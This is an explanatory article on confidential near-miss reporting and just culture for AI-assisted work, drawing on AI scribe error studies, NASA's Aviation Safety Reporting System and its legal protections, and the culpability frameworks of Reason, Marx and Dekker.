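# Confidential near-miss reporting and just culture for AI-assisted work

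## What is a confidential near-miss report, and why might AI-assisted work need one?

In a confidential near-miss report, a person describes an event they were involved in that could have caused harm but did not, and the recipient keeps their name private. The aim is to learn about a danger before it hurts anyone. Pilots and others in US aviation have filed such reports since 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, and other industries have tried to copy it. AI-assisted work, in which a person uses, checks or acts on the output of an AI system and remains answerable for the result, also produces near misses, though most of them look dull.

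In an invented example, a family doctor sees a patient with a sore knee while an AI scribe listens to the consultation and drafts the clinical note. The patient mentions that his mother takes warfarin, a blood thinner, but the draft lists it among the patient's own drugs. The doctor notices, deletes the line and signs the note. The correction takes a few seconds, the doctor tells nobody, and the signed note contains no trace of the error.

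Real scribes make this sort of error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. Two AI models from different developers then tried to refute each suspected error, with a third to settle disagreements, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one error that was not refuted. One note replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. On a sample of the same notes, the percentage with errors ranged from 28% to 97% depending on how strict the checker was. In Ontario, a public agency tested scribes on two simulated recordings before approving them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 12 of the 20 approved products recorded a different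 drug from the one the doctor prescribed.

Errors in AI-assisted work can also go unreported after someone catches them. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a large US hospital system whose doctors could comment on any AI-drafted note in the app. The doctors commented on 0.93% of 50,123 patient encounters, and 415 of the 470 doctors never commented. Some of the notes without comments were presumably fine, but Dai and colleagues point out that a doctor can also correct an error without reporting it.

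### Hazard, near miss, incident and harm

The scribe's tendency to record any drug mentioned as one the patient takes is a *hazard*, a circumstance with the potential to cause harm. It existed before this patient's visit and remains after the doctor fixes the note. The wrong line in this draft is an event, and because the doctor caught it, it is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not, either by luck or because someone or something stopped it. *Harm* is the injury or loss itself, which here would be a bleed if a hospital later admitted the patient, relied on the list and gave him warfarin.

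Safety bodies define "near miss" differently. The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) restricts it to incidents that never reached the patient, such as when staff connect a unit of blood to the wrong person's line but disconnect it before the transfusion starts. If the blood goes in and happens to be compatible, that is a "no harm incident". PSNet's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019), a primer from the US government's patient safety site, includes events where luck prevented harm, because it defines a near miss as differing from a preventable injury only in its outcome. The National Academies' *Patient Safety* (2004) likewise includes events where chance, prevention or mitigation averted harm, and notes that the literature has several definitions. If a hospital mistakenly gives a patient warfarin for two days with no ill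 effect, the event is therefore a no harm incident under the World Health Organization's definition but a near miss under PSNet's. The wider definition suits AI-assisted work better, because a wrong line in a shared record may affect a patient's care in untraceable ways, and many events would be unclassifiable if the definition depended on whether they "reached" the patient.

Sources disagree more about the word "incident". Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use it for both near misses and harmful events. NHS England's *Policy guidance on recording patient safety events and levels of harm* does the same for Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE), England's national recording system. Staff there record an event even when someone stepped in before it did any damage, for example when a nurse picks up a medicine stored at the wrong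 temperature and a colleague spots the problem in time. But Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reserve "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm and call an event that could plausibly have led to harm an "AI hazard". The deleted warfarin is therefore an incident in an English hospital but a hazard under the OECD's definition, so incident counts from the two systems measure different things.

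A near miss can reveal the causes of an accident without anyone being hurt, if the two differ only in outcome. Near misses are also far more common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm, and another estimate that near misses outnumber harmful events by as much as 300 to one. These figures come from healthcare, and Wei and Heim acknowledge that it is still a supposition that AI errors follow the same pattern.

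### Who learns the reporter's name, and who has to report

In a *confidential* report, the receiver knows who sent it, at least for a time, and keeps that from everyone else. In an *anonymous* report, nobody knows who sent it. In an *open* report, the name stays attached, and some open reports are fully public. Unlike an anonymous report, a confidential one lets an analyst phone the doctor and ask whether the patient mentioned warfarin at all or the scribe invented it, which would be a different fault with a different fix. Research that Wei and Heim review has also found that anonymity does not remove the fear it is meant to remove. In a clinic with four doctors and only one patient with a sore knee on Tuesday, colleagues can guess who sent the report. To deal with this, staff at confidential schemes de-identify each report after the follow-up by removing whatever could reveal the reporter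 or others involved.

Reports can also be mandatory or voluntary. Laws mostly require reports of severe harm, such as a death or a serious injury. Near-miss schemes tend to be voluntary, and a duty to report seems unlikely to work for an event that only one person saw and that left no trace. Regulators usually collect mandatory reports partly to hold someone responsible, while voluntary schemes usually exist for learning. Wei and Heim found few systems that do both, because the prospect of a fine deters the people who know most from reporting. NHS England's system makes recording compulsory in certain circumstances and strongly encourages it in the rest. Under the doctrine of *just culture*, a scheme should forgive honest mistakes but not gross negligence or deliberate harm.

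Near-miss reporting differs from whistleblowing, which Wei and Heim leave out of their study. A whistleblower exposes wrongdoing, usually by someone more powerful, while a near-miss reporter describes a routine event, often the reporter's own slip. The doctor with the warfarin line has nobody to accuse, but needs protection from the consequences of an admission. An employee would be a whistleblower if they revealed that a manager at the scribe's maker knew the product inserted drugs and hid this from hospitals. That employee would need protection from the people they accused.

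In the invented case, the doctor is more likely to stay silent because the next patient is waiting and nothing seems to have happened than out of fear. Fear is the standard explanation for missing reports, and Wei and Heim call it a primary one, but this doctor did good work in catching the error and has little to admit. Confidentiality starts to matter if the doctor signed without reading and a pharmacist rang two days later to ask about the warfarin, or if the clinic had never approved the scribe. Those near misses are more informative, and a sensible person would keep quiet about them without a promise of protection.

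### Automation bias and the slow slide

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies from aviation, medicine and the military. They explained the bias by people's limited attention, less of which they give to tasks the machine appears to be handling. The 2026 paper argues that language models may make the bias worse because their output comes with a fluent explanation that makes it more believable.

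Explaining an AI's output does not seem to do much to protect people from its errors. In a randomised study that *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell, and visual explanations of the AI's output did not eliminate the drop.

How often people accept wrong AI advice is harder to establish. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged tissue samples and then saw an AI's estimate. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%, and good advice corrected a wrong judgement in 29 others. Under time pressure, wrong advice overturned correct judgements about as often, but the errors seemed to be larger. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes another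 pathology trial, in which accuracy dropped after AI advice in only 0.6% of observations. The difference between these figures is weak evidence of how readily people accept bad advice, because both are shares of all cases, including those where the AI was right. An AI that seldom errs will produce a low number however gullible its users are. The *catch rate*, the share of the tool's errors that people notice before harm is done, would be more useful to a hospital, but neither figure measures it.

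Automation bias also limits what near-miss reports can show, because people can only report errors that somebody noticed. A doctor who overlooks the warfarin line has nothing to report, and a clinic where staff have mostly stopped checking may send in very few reports.

That collapse can be gradual. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and described a *normalization of deviance*, in which small departures from safe practice come to seem normal because nothing bad follows. A few engineers had warned repeatedly against launching in temperatures below the range the rockets were designed for, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's account to AI.

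A clinic could gradually come to accept an AI scribe's errors. In the first week, the doctor reads every line of every draft. Errors are rare enough that most of this reading finds nothing, so by the third month the doctor reads the plan and skims the drug list. New staff hear that the scribe sometimes makes up a drug and that they should just delete it. The clinic now treats a record system that invents medication as normal, though nobody decided that it was acceptable. Because each deletion leaves a clean note, a manager who audits the signed notes will find nothing wrong. The software may not record whether doctors checked the drafts, either. The Auditor General of Ontario found that doctors there did not have to confirm in the scribe that they had reviewed a note.

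Near-miss reports could make this visible early, because they record errors that would otherwise leave no trace once corrected. The most useful detail may be who caught the error. If doctors catch the wrong drugs in January while reading the draft, but by June pharmacists and patients are catching them by querying prescriptions, then the first check is weakening, and the clinic knows it before anyone is harmed. The number of reports is a poorer guide. As'ad notes in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care* that leaders who see reports rise cannot tell whether care has become more dangerous or staff more willing to report.

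Normalization also affects reporting. Once staff regard invented drugs as an ordinary nuisance, they stop seeing the deletion of one as worth reporting. A reporting scheme is therefore more likely to work if it starts when the tool is introduced than if it starts a year later. Reports are also not enough on their own. The Challenger engineers spoke up, and Kroll and colleagues conclude that dissent needs both a protected channel and real power to affect the decision.

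### What changes when the error is an AI tool's

Much of this would apply to a tired human typist. Three things would not, or not to the same degree.

A fault in an AI scribe can recur for everyone who uses it, whereas a typist's error is mostly confined to that typist. Fox and colleagues found that one of their three products kept leaving out the diagnosis the doctor had told the patient. This happened in 22 separate consultations and with both note templates they tried, but in neither of the other products. A doctor who sees this once will take it for an oversight and type the diagnosis in, so only someone who can compare many such corrections will recognize a defect in the product. Software can also fail everywhere at once. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a badly formatted update to a popular security program that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers. A report of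 one AI error is therefore more useful than a report of one typing error, because the same AI error may be occurring in hundreds of other consulting rooms.

The tool's maker may also replace the underlying model without notice. A doctor who had learned to check the drug list could then have a scribe that gets drugs right and family history wrong. Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version identifier for any of the three products and had to label their notes by date instead. Two reports of the same error a month apart may therefore concern one fault or two, and an analyst cannot begin to tell which without at least the product's name and the date.

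Finally, the person who catches the error may not know that AI was involved. The pharmacist who rings about the warfarin sees a drug list with a doctor's signature under it. If the pharmacist reports the event, the report will describe a doctor's mistake and won't mention the scribe. Unapproved tools make this worse. The Auditor General of Ontario reported that at an Ontario hospital in September 2024, an AI transcription tool that a former staff member had used recorded a meeting about patients and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff. People who receive a document like that may not realise AI wrote it, so some will wrongly answer "no" when a reporting form asks whether AI was involved.

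## How does aviation get people to report their own mistakes?

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud when it hit a Virginia mountaintop. Everyone on board died. A controller had cleared the crew for the approach when they were about 44 nautical miles from the airport. They took this as permission to descend immediately to 1,800 feet, which was safe only much closer to the airport. The captain noticed a minimum of 3,400 feet on the chart, but after discussing it with the crew, he decided that the clearance allowed them to go lower.

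Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach at night but missed the mountain. They realised after landing how low they had been and told United, which had started an internal reporting programme that January. United raised the matter with the Dulles tower and asked several of its own pilots to read the chart. They all read it correctly, so the airline saw no need to recommend anything to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. It sent a notice to its own crews. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) recounts that no system existed for passing such a warning to other airlines' pilots.

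A reporting scheme would have spread United's warning, but somebody would still have had to act on it. TWA had written to the FAA in 1970 that pilots and controllers might understand an approach clearance differently, and had called the situation potentially disastrous. The FAA promised a study and sent controllers a cautionary notice, but cancelled the notice the following June.

At the hearings after the crash, witnesses testified that pilots and controllers kept unsafe events to themselves because they feared punishment. In the spring of 1975, the FAA started its own reporting programme and offered to waive penalties for people who reported promptly. The waiver also covered others involved in the event, but excluded crimes, accidents, recklessness, wilful misconduct and gross negligence. Pilots still hesitated. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, William Reynard, a lawyer who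 directed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) from 1980 to 1996, attributes this to people's reluctance to describe their own errors to an authority that can discipline them, whatever it promises.

So the FAA asked NASA to receive the reports instead. NASA did aviation research but had no power to punish anyone in the industry, and it wanted the data for its work on human error. The two agencies signed an agreement in August 1975, and ASRS opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays for most of the system but may not see who files the reports. To maintain this separation, NASA bars ASRS analysts and managers from also working for the FAA or an airline. Pilots' unions and other industry groups sat on an advisory committee from the beginning. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a NASA paper from about 2002, credits them with much of the scheme's acceptance.

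### What happens to one report

Suppose a controller tells an airliner's crew to cross a certain point at 11,000 feet. The first officer enters the restriction in the flight management computer, which steers the plane along a programmed route, but then selects a descent setting that doesn't apply it. The plane crosses the point 1,200 feet too high. The controller asks about the altitude, the crew correct it, and no other aircraft is near.

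That evening the first officer fills in a form on the ASRS website. The identity strip at the top holds her name and contact details, and below it she describes what happened. When the report arrives, staff stamp it with the date and check whether it describes a crime or an accident, since ASRS protects neither. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Both kinds of report are sent with the reporter's name attached. In Reynard's time an aviation lawyer did this screening, and staff told the reporter where the report had gone.

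Hers is neither, so it stays with ASRS. Two analysts look at each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and decide how much further work it needs. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. One of them may phone the first officer to ask which setting she chose and what the display showed. ASRS's mandate forbids its staff to verify or refute a report with other people, so the record will contain only her version of events.

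The analyst then returns the identity strip to her as a receipt, and NASA keeps no copy. The analyst also de-identifies the text, removing the names of people and companies. From then on, NASA cannot connect her with the report, so the confidential report has become anonymous. The drawback is that an analyst who thinks of another question a month later cannot ask her.

When a report describes a hazard that could affect other people, ASRS sends an alert message to an organisation that can fix it, but it cannot order a fix. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move an X painted on an area of pavement so that nobody would mistake the area for a taxiway. After another, the FAA found that two charts showed different directions for a holding pattern and set a date for correcting them. A third alert concerned ramp procedures at Charlotte, where the airport concluded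 that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. ASRS analysts cannot check reports, so whoever receives an alert has to work out whether the problem is a wider hazard or one person's mistake.

Staff put every report into a broad category, but only those that analysts choose for fuller study go into the public database. For these, the analysts merge reports of the same event into one record and code what contributed to the event. According to Reynard, they also code the "recovery" factors, which kept the incident from becoming an accident. A second analyst checks the coding, and staff destroy the original report.

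The first officer's mistake may also appear, without her name, in *CALLBACK*, a monthly newsletter of excerpts from reports. In Reynard's day, ASRS returned the identity strip with the latest issue, a letter of thanks and two blank forms. He thought most people would stop reporting if they saw no results. He also warned against dismissing dull reports, because reports that looked trivial alone had helped reveal a real problem when analysts read them together.

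### The legal bargain

Reynard distinguishes *use immunity*, which limits what the authorities may do with the report, from *transactional immunity*, which spares the reporter a penalty for the event itself.

A federal regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, has provided use immunity since 1979. The FAA may not use an ASRS report, or information derived from one, in any enforcement action, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. The FAA also promises not to ask NASA for reports. It can still act on what it learns elsewhere. The controller in the example saw the wrong altitude on a screen, so the FAA could pursue the first officer without knowing that she had filed a report.

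The waiver of penalties exists for that situation. Its terms are in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular numbered 00-46F. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if four conditions hold:

1. The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
2. It did not involve a crime, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competency.
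3. No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation within the previous five years.
4. The person can prove that they sent a report to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

The first officer qualifies. She meant to obey the restriction and chose the wrong setting by mistake. Nobody crashed or committed a crime, and one slip does not suggest she is unfit to fly. Her record is clean, and the stamped strip proves she reported the same day. She can send ASRS as many reports as she likes, but if the FAA records a violation this time, the third condition will rule out another waiver for five years.

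A pilot who took off from Addison Airport in deteriorating weather in April 1991 did not qualify for the waiver. A judge had waived the penalty, but the NTSB, which also hears appeals in these cases, reinstated it because the pilot's conduct did not meet the first condition. The first officer did not know that she was breaking the restriction, whereas a pilot who can see the weather closing in decides to go anyway.

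"Inadvertent" means more than "not deliberate". Shackelford's *Proving Inadvertence to Support an ASRP Waiver of Sanction*, a law-firm article, reports a ruling in which the NTSB accepted that a pilot's conduct was not deliberate but refused the waiver because it was not inadvertent. A pilot who never bothers to check the altitude might be refused for the same reason, since he does not intend to fly at the wrong height but does choose not to look. In another case, a flight instructor twice entered the restricted airspace around Washington without authorisation. The D.C. Circuit (2009), a federal appeals court, held that the NTSB could reasonably find that this was not inadvertent. The instructor knew the airspace, and the plane's transponder, which identifies it on radar, had worked both times once someone told him to switch it to the correct channel.

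In *Boeta v. Federal Aviation Administration*, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, reversed the NTSB on the waiver and threw out a pilot's 60-day suspension. A pilot deciding whether to report can be sure that the FAA will not use the report, but has to guess whether the waiver will apply. Filing is still sensible, because the report adds nothing to the case against the pilot and the pilot cannot get the waiver without it.

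The ban on using reports is a regulation, while the waiver is set out in a circular that, by its own terms, does not have the force of law. The waiver has also been more contested. The FAA narrowed it in July 1979, and Reynard believed that keeping the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and the reporting scheme. He thought a scheme might succeed without any waiver but not without a ban on using reports. His opinion comes from running one scheme, which had both protections. The number of reports kept growing under the narrower waiver, which fits his view, but air traffic grew too.

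### Who reports, and what has come of it

By April 2026 ASRS had received more than 2.3 million reports. It averaged about 400 a month in its early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. Pilots still send most of them, though a smaller share than in the 1990s. The table compares the intake in March 1996, from NASA's *Bill Reynard A Lawyer for All Seasons* (1996), with the intake in February 2026.

| Reporter | March 1996 | February 2026 |
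|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (including air taxi in 2026) | 1,815 | 4,695 |
| General aviation pilots | 637 | 1,418 |
| Controllers | 83 | 266 |
| Flight attendants | – | 1,302 |
| Mechanics | – | 260 |
| Dispatchers | – | 233 |
| Military and other | – | 672 |
| Cabin crew, mechanics, military and other, counted together | 33 | – |
| **Total** | **2,568** | **8,846** |

Pilots' share of reports fell from 95% to 69%. Flight attendants now send about half as many reports as all users of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) did in March 1996. ASRS also receives reports electronically from airlines' own schemes, so the growth is not only due to more people deciding to write to NASA.

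When the total stood at about 297,000 reports, Reynard wrote that reporters admitted human error in more than 70% of them. Most of these admissions lead to no alert. ASRS issued 36 alerts in February 2026, about one for every 246 reports it received. In its first quarter of operation, it issued 130 alerts on 1,464 reports, about one for every 11, according to the abstract of *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The rate has probably fallen partly because several people may now report the same event. Early reporters may also have had a backlog of old hazards to report.

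NASA credits ASRS with a part in several changes to how airlines fly. Around 1979 it helped to develop crew resource management, which is training in how crews work together and make decisions. It contributed considerably to the sterile cockpit rule of 1981, which restricts non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. NASA also traces the beginnings of a collision-warning system to ASRS, along with the change of job title from "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", made because the old title suggested someone with nothing to do. Reynard conceded that nobody can document an accident that did not happen. These are also NASA's own claims, and other bodies worked on the same changes.

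Other industries have borrowed the model, and NASA itself now runs a similar scheme for railways.

### What pilots reported about automation

Aviation's closest precedent for AI tools is the computer that flies the plane while the crew supervise it. Pilots have been reporting its unexpected behavior to ASRS for decades. NPR's *Air Safety on Autopilot* (2011) reviewed nearly 2,500 ASRS alerts from the previous decade and found dozens about systems that had not worked as pilots expected. In one, an Airbus A330 climbed by itself whatever the pilot did. In another, the navigation screens froze and the crew found their way to an airport with a basic compass.

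In *A Review and Discussion of Flight Management System Incidents*, Eldredge, Mangold and Dodd (1992) analysed 99 reports from 1988 and 1989. The most common result was a missed altitude restriction, as in the first officer's case. Crews either did not understand what the automation was doing or could not reprogram it quickly enough after a controller changed the plan. The pilots had described their own slips, but Eldredge and colleagues took them as evidence about the equipment. They concluded that the flight management system did not lead pilots through the steps of a task and that the information pilots needed was badly placed. They wanted designers to restructure the screens and the logic behind them.

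Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, later searched the database for reports by airline crews in 2012 that mentioned automation. Of the 558 they found, 234 described the automation doing something the pilots did not expect. More than half of these surprises came during arrival and approach, when controllers often change a flight's instructions, and only 13% came during cruise. In 64% of the surprises, the plane's speed or position had changed substantially by the time the crew noticed.

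Trippe and Mauro identified what triggered the surprise in 213 cases. Pilots' own actions triggered it in 66% of them, and the automation or another aircraft system did in 24%. The pilot acted without an outside prompt in only 28% of the pilot-triggered cases. In 52%, the pilots were trying to follow a controller's instruction, and in the other 20% they were dealing with an equipment problem. A tally of "human error" would have supported only better training. Trippe and Mauro recommended that, along with displays that show where the plane is about to go and fewer last-minute changes from controllers.

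The reports were less informative about faults inside the machine. Pilots often wrote that they had called maintenance but rarely what the mechanics found, so Trippe and Mauro could seldom confirm that a component had failed. Similarly, a doctor who reports that an AI scribe invented a drug will be able to describe the output but not its cause.

ASRS reports also record who caught the problem. Pilots noticed first in 78% of Trippe and Mauro's cases. When the plane had strayed off course, however, controllers noticed before the pilots 63% of the time. A controller watches the flight on separate equipment and knows where it should be. AI-assisted work often has no equivalent observer, as in the knee consultation, where nobody else is listening.

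More automation does not necessarily make people notice fewer errors. *Who or what saved the day* (Degani, Chappell and Hayes, 1991) compared reports of altitude deviations from "glass" cockpits, which have computer displays, with reports from traditional ones. Crews in glass cockpits caught proportionally more of the deviations themselves, while controllers tended to catch more of those involving traditional cockpits. The new displays gave crews extra ways to detect a problem, such as the map. This finding is only slightly reassuring about automation bias, because deviations that nobody noticed are missing from both sets of reports. Eldredge and colleagues likewise warn that their own data, which come from voluntary reports, are useful for identifying the kinds of problem that occur but unreliable for estimating their frequency.

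Aviation is also a limited precedent because pilots' reports are a better guide to how people misread and supervise a tool than to how a language model goes wrong. Trippe and Mauro found that in many cases the automation did exactly what the crew had programmed, and the crew were surprised because they thought they had programmed something else. A better display can expose that mismatch. But when an AI scribe replaces ibuprofen with nifedipine, nobody has given it a wrong instruction, and there is no programmed plan to display.

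### Reporting to one's own airline

Many airlines also run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) under an agreement with the pilots' union and the FAA. The committee that reviews the reports includes the airline and the FAA, both of which ASRS was built to keep at a distance. The FAA gives pilots limited immunity for what they report.

Unlike ASRS, the committee can fit a remedy to the airline's routes, procedures and training, because its members know them. *ASRS: The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems* grants that such "closed" schemes may gather company-specific information that people would not send to a national system in any volume. It also warns that pilots may hold back about their own and their colleagues' mistakes, that worries about liability can distort an investigation, and that a company may be tempted to suppress a report that makes it look bad. NASA was comparing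 the rival model with its own, but the objections are reasonable.

Smaller operators can share a programme. The Air Charter Safety Foundation runs one for its members, and its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events, as several people may report the same event. There were fewer reports than the year before, which the foundation takes as an encouraging sign that its members' safety measures are working. It also plans to watch for "reporting fatigue", which is right because reports would also fall if pilots had grown tired of writing them.

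The most serious weakness of a closed scheme, which the crash of Flight 514 exposed, is that its warnings may not reach other airlines. United's internal programme worked as intended. A crew reported its mistake and the airline warned its pilots, but TWA's pilots flew the same approach without the warning. Most ASAPs now support sharing their reports with ASRS, so an airline can deal with its own part of a problem while NASA's analysts look for the same problem elsewhere.

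## Which mistakes made with an AI tool should go unpunished?

The FAA waives penalties only for inadvertent violations, and it decides which violations those are. Most people who use AI tools have no similar waiver. If a doctor admits to signing an AI-drafted note without reading it, the clinic decides whether to punish them, or a licensing board or prosecutor does if a patient was hurt. Employers in aviation and healthcare often base that decision on just culture. Under all its main versions, honest slips go unpunished, but the versions differ on how to treat people who knowingly break a rule, and much careless AI use does break a rule.

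### Reason's chart and the substitution test

In an influential early account, *Engineering a Safety Culture*, the psychologist James Reason (1997) rejected both punishing every unsafe act and excusing every one. He argued that most unsafe acts arise from the conditions people work in, but that staff also know who habitually bends the rules and lose faith in a disciplinary system that ignores those people. He guessed from experience that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless.

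To find the others, a manager applies his decision chart separately to each unsafe act in an accident or serious near miss:

1. Did the person intend both the act and its bad consequences? If so, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts.
2. Had they taken alcohol or unauthorised drugs? This is usually culpable, though less so if they were treating an illness.
3. Did they knowingly break a safety procedure? If the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct, the act may be reckless. If it wasn't, the fault lies mostly with the system.
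4. Might a comparable colleague have made the same error? If so, it is probably blameless. If not, the manager looks for gaps in training, selection or experience before considering negligence.

The fourth question is the *substitution test*, which Reason credits to Neil Johnston. The manager imagines replacing the person with someone of similar qualifications and experience, who sees only what the person saw at the time. If the replacement would probably have done the same, blame serves only to hide faults in the system. Reason also suggests asking real colleagues whether they could be sure they wouldn't make the same mistake.

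Someone can fail the test and still be blameless. A technician's faulty wiring contributed to the 1988 Clapham Junction rail disaster in London. Reason thinks the technician would fail the test, but blames the system because the man had largely taught himself, without adequate training or supervision. Many people have learned to use chatbots in much the same way.

### Marx's three behaviours

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer, did most to bring just culture into healthcare. His *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"* (2001) used four overlapping labels: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violation. Marx classed one technologist's mistake, fetching the wrong units of blood after an interruption, as both human error and negligence, so the negligence label did little to distinguish blameworthy people from forgetful ones. By PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007),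 he had settled on three behaviours. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior*, from the US patient safety organisation ECRI, matches each with a response. The examples in the table are invented.

| Behaviour | The person's state of mind | Response | Example with an AI scribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human error | Did not mean to do it | Console them and redesign the system | A doctor means to delete a wrong drug but deletes the line below |
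| At-risk behaviour | Took a shortcut without seeing the risk, or thought the risk justified | Coach them and remove the reasons for the shortcut | A doctor skims the drafts because they are usually right |
| Recklessness | Knew the risk was substantial and unjustifiable, and took it anyway | Discipline them | A doctor who has seen the scribe invent drugs all week signs 40 notes unread to leave early |

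The hardest distinction is between at-risk behaviour and recklessness. ECRI's test is whether the person consciously disregarded a serious risk, not whether they disregarded a rule. A pharmacist who rushes past drug-interaction warnings knows the policy, but years of harmless shortcuts have made the danger hard to see.

Marx holds people accountable for the risks they choose to take, whatever the outcome, and two of his examples from 2001 show how far this departs from ordinary ideas of blame. In the first, a phlebotomist knew that she had to label tubes at the bedside, but a patient was complaining about the bright lights, so she turned them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station. There she put the patient's name on someone else's tube by mistake, and the patient later had a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Marx did not consider her reckless, because she saw no significant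 risk in moving. He also asked whether she would have told the truth if every knowing violation led to discipline. In the second, a technologist forged a colleague's initials on a safety check to avoid speaking to a supervisor she disliked. Marx called this reckless, even though the blood was correct and nobody was hurt.

Romania's air traffic service is stricter about rules. It sets out its policy in EUROCONTROL's *Just Culture…Revisited* (2023), a magazine issue from the European air traffic organisation. Under that policy, people are accountable whenever they knowingly violate a safety procedure, and that would include the phlebotomist.

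European aviation law leaves room for both views. *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes the legal definition, under which employers do not punish front-line staff for conduct "commensurate with their experience and training" but do not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts. The phlebotomist's conduct could count as a wilful violation. But the preamble to the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), sets a higher bar for using someone's report against them. It requires wilful misconduct, or serious disregard of an obvious risk together with a profound failure of professional care. The European Commission later reported difficulties in implementing the regulation, especially its provisions on just culture.

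### Dekker's objection

In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) questions the idea of a line between culpable and blameless acts. He argues that culpability is a judgement people make afterwards rather than a property of the act, so what matters is who gets to make it. He supports this by criticising Reason's questions for deciding culpability. Workers constantly adapt written procedures to get the job done, and calling an adaptation a "violation" assumes that the rule was right. Training that looks deficient from one angle may be normal for the industry.

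One of Dekker's examples is a British surgeon in New Zealand whom prosecutors charged with manslaughter after three patients died. Dekker points out that the deaths could also be evidence of poor checks on doctors who move between countries, or of a hospital that gave the surgeon medical students instead of regular junior staff. Each reading leads to a different remedy. The number of Marx's categories has changed from four to three and then, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), to five, which supports Dekker's point that the line is movable.

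Dekker (2024) proposes a *restorative* just culture, which replaces the line between culpable and blameless mistakes with three questions. They ask who was harmed, what those people need now, and who has an obligation to provide it. Suppose an AI scribe's false warfarin entry reaches a hospital and a patient bleeds. The patient needs treatment and an honest explanation, and the hospital and the doctor are obliged to provide them. The doctor may need help returning to work. Other clinics need a warning and a repaired product, which only the maker can supply. All of this can begin before anyone decides whether the doctor was culpable.

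*Why 'just culture' needs philosophy* (van Baarle, Widdershoven and Molewijk, 2025) warns that just culture can become a management slogan. The approach also fits near misses less well than accidents, because the first question has only a hypothetical answer when nobody was hurt. An employer still has to decide what to do about the technologist who forged the initials.

The main argument for charts is that they make decisions more consistent. In PSNet's *Making Just Culture a Reality*, Fairview Health Services, a hospital group in Minnesota, describes staff frustrated by leaders' decisions that seemed inconsistent and irrational. It argues that an organised way of evaluating choices draws attention away from how badly things turned out. Regulators use charts too. The *Decision-making chart* from Traficom, Finland's transport agency, is based on Reason's.

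The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Dekker accepts that the chart's questions may be a good start but objects to the belief that a clear line is enough. Reason wanted a "jury" of the person's peers to answer some of the questions, which partly settles who decides. An employer could use a chart and announce in advance who will apply it and who will hear an appeal.

A chart won't help much if managers apply it to some staff and not others. Marx found that hospital staff had very different ideas of accountability for a doctor and a nurse who had both not cleaned their hands. In the EUROCONTROL issue, the pilot and researcher James Norman reports that US pilots and flight dispatchers had more supportive conditions for reporting than controllers and mechanics.

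### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to get a sedative called Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. She searched a computerised drug cabinet for the first letters of the brand name, but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used the override function, searched again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles people breathe with. Unlike Versed, which is a liquid, vecuronium is a powder, and its vial cap carried a warning that it was a paralysing agent. Vaught mixed it, injected it and left without monitoring Murphey, who died the next day.

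Vaught admitted the mistake as soon as colleagues discovered it. The hospital dismissed her but did not report the error to the state as the law required, and regulators learned of it from an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged her with reckless homicide in 2019. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of that charge but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. The state nursing board had already revoked her licence.

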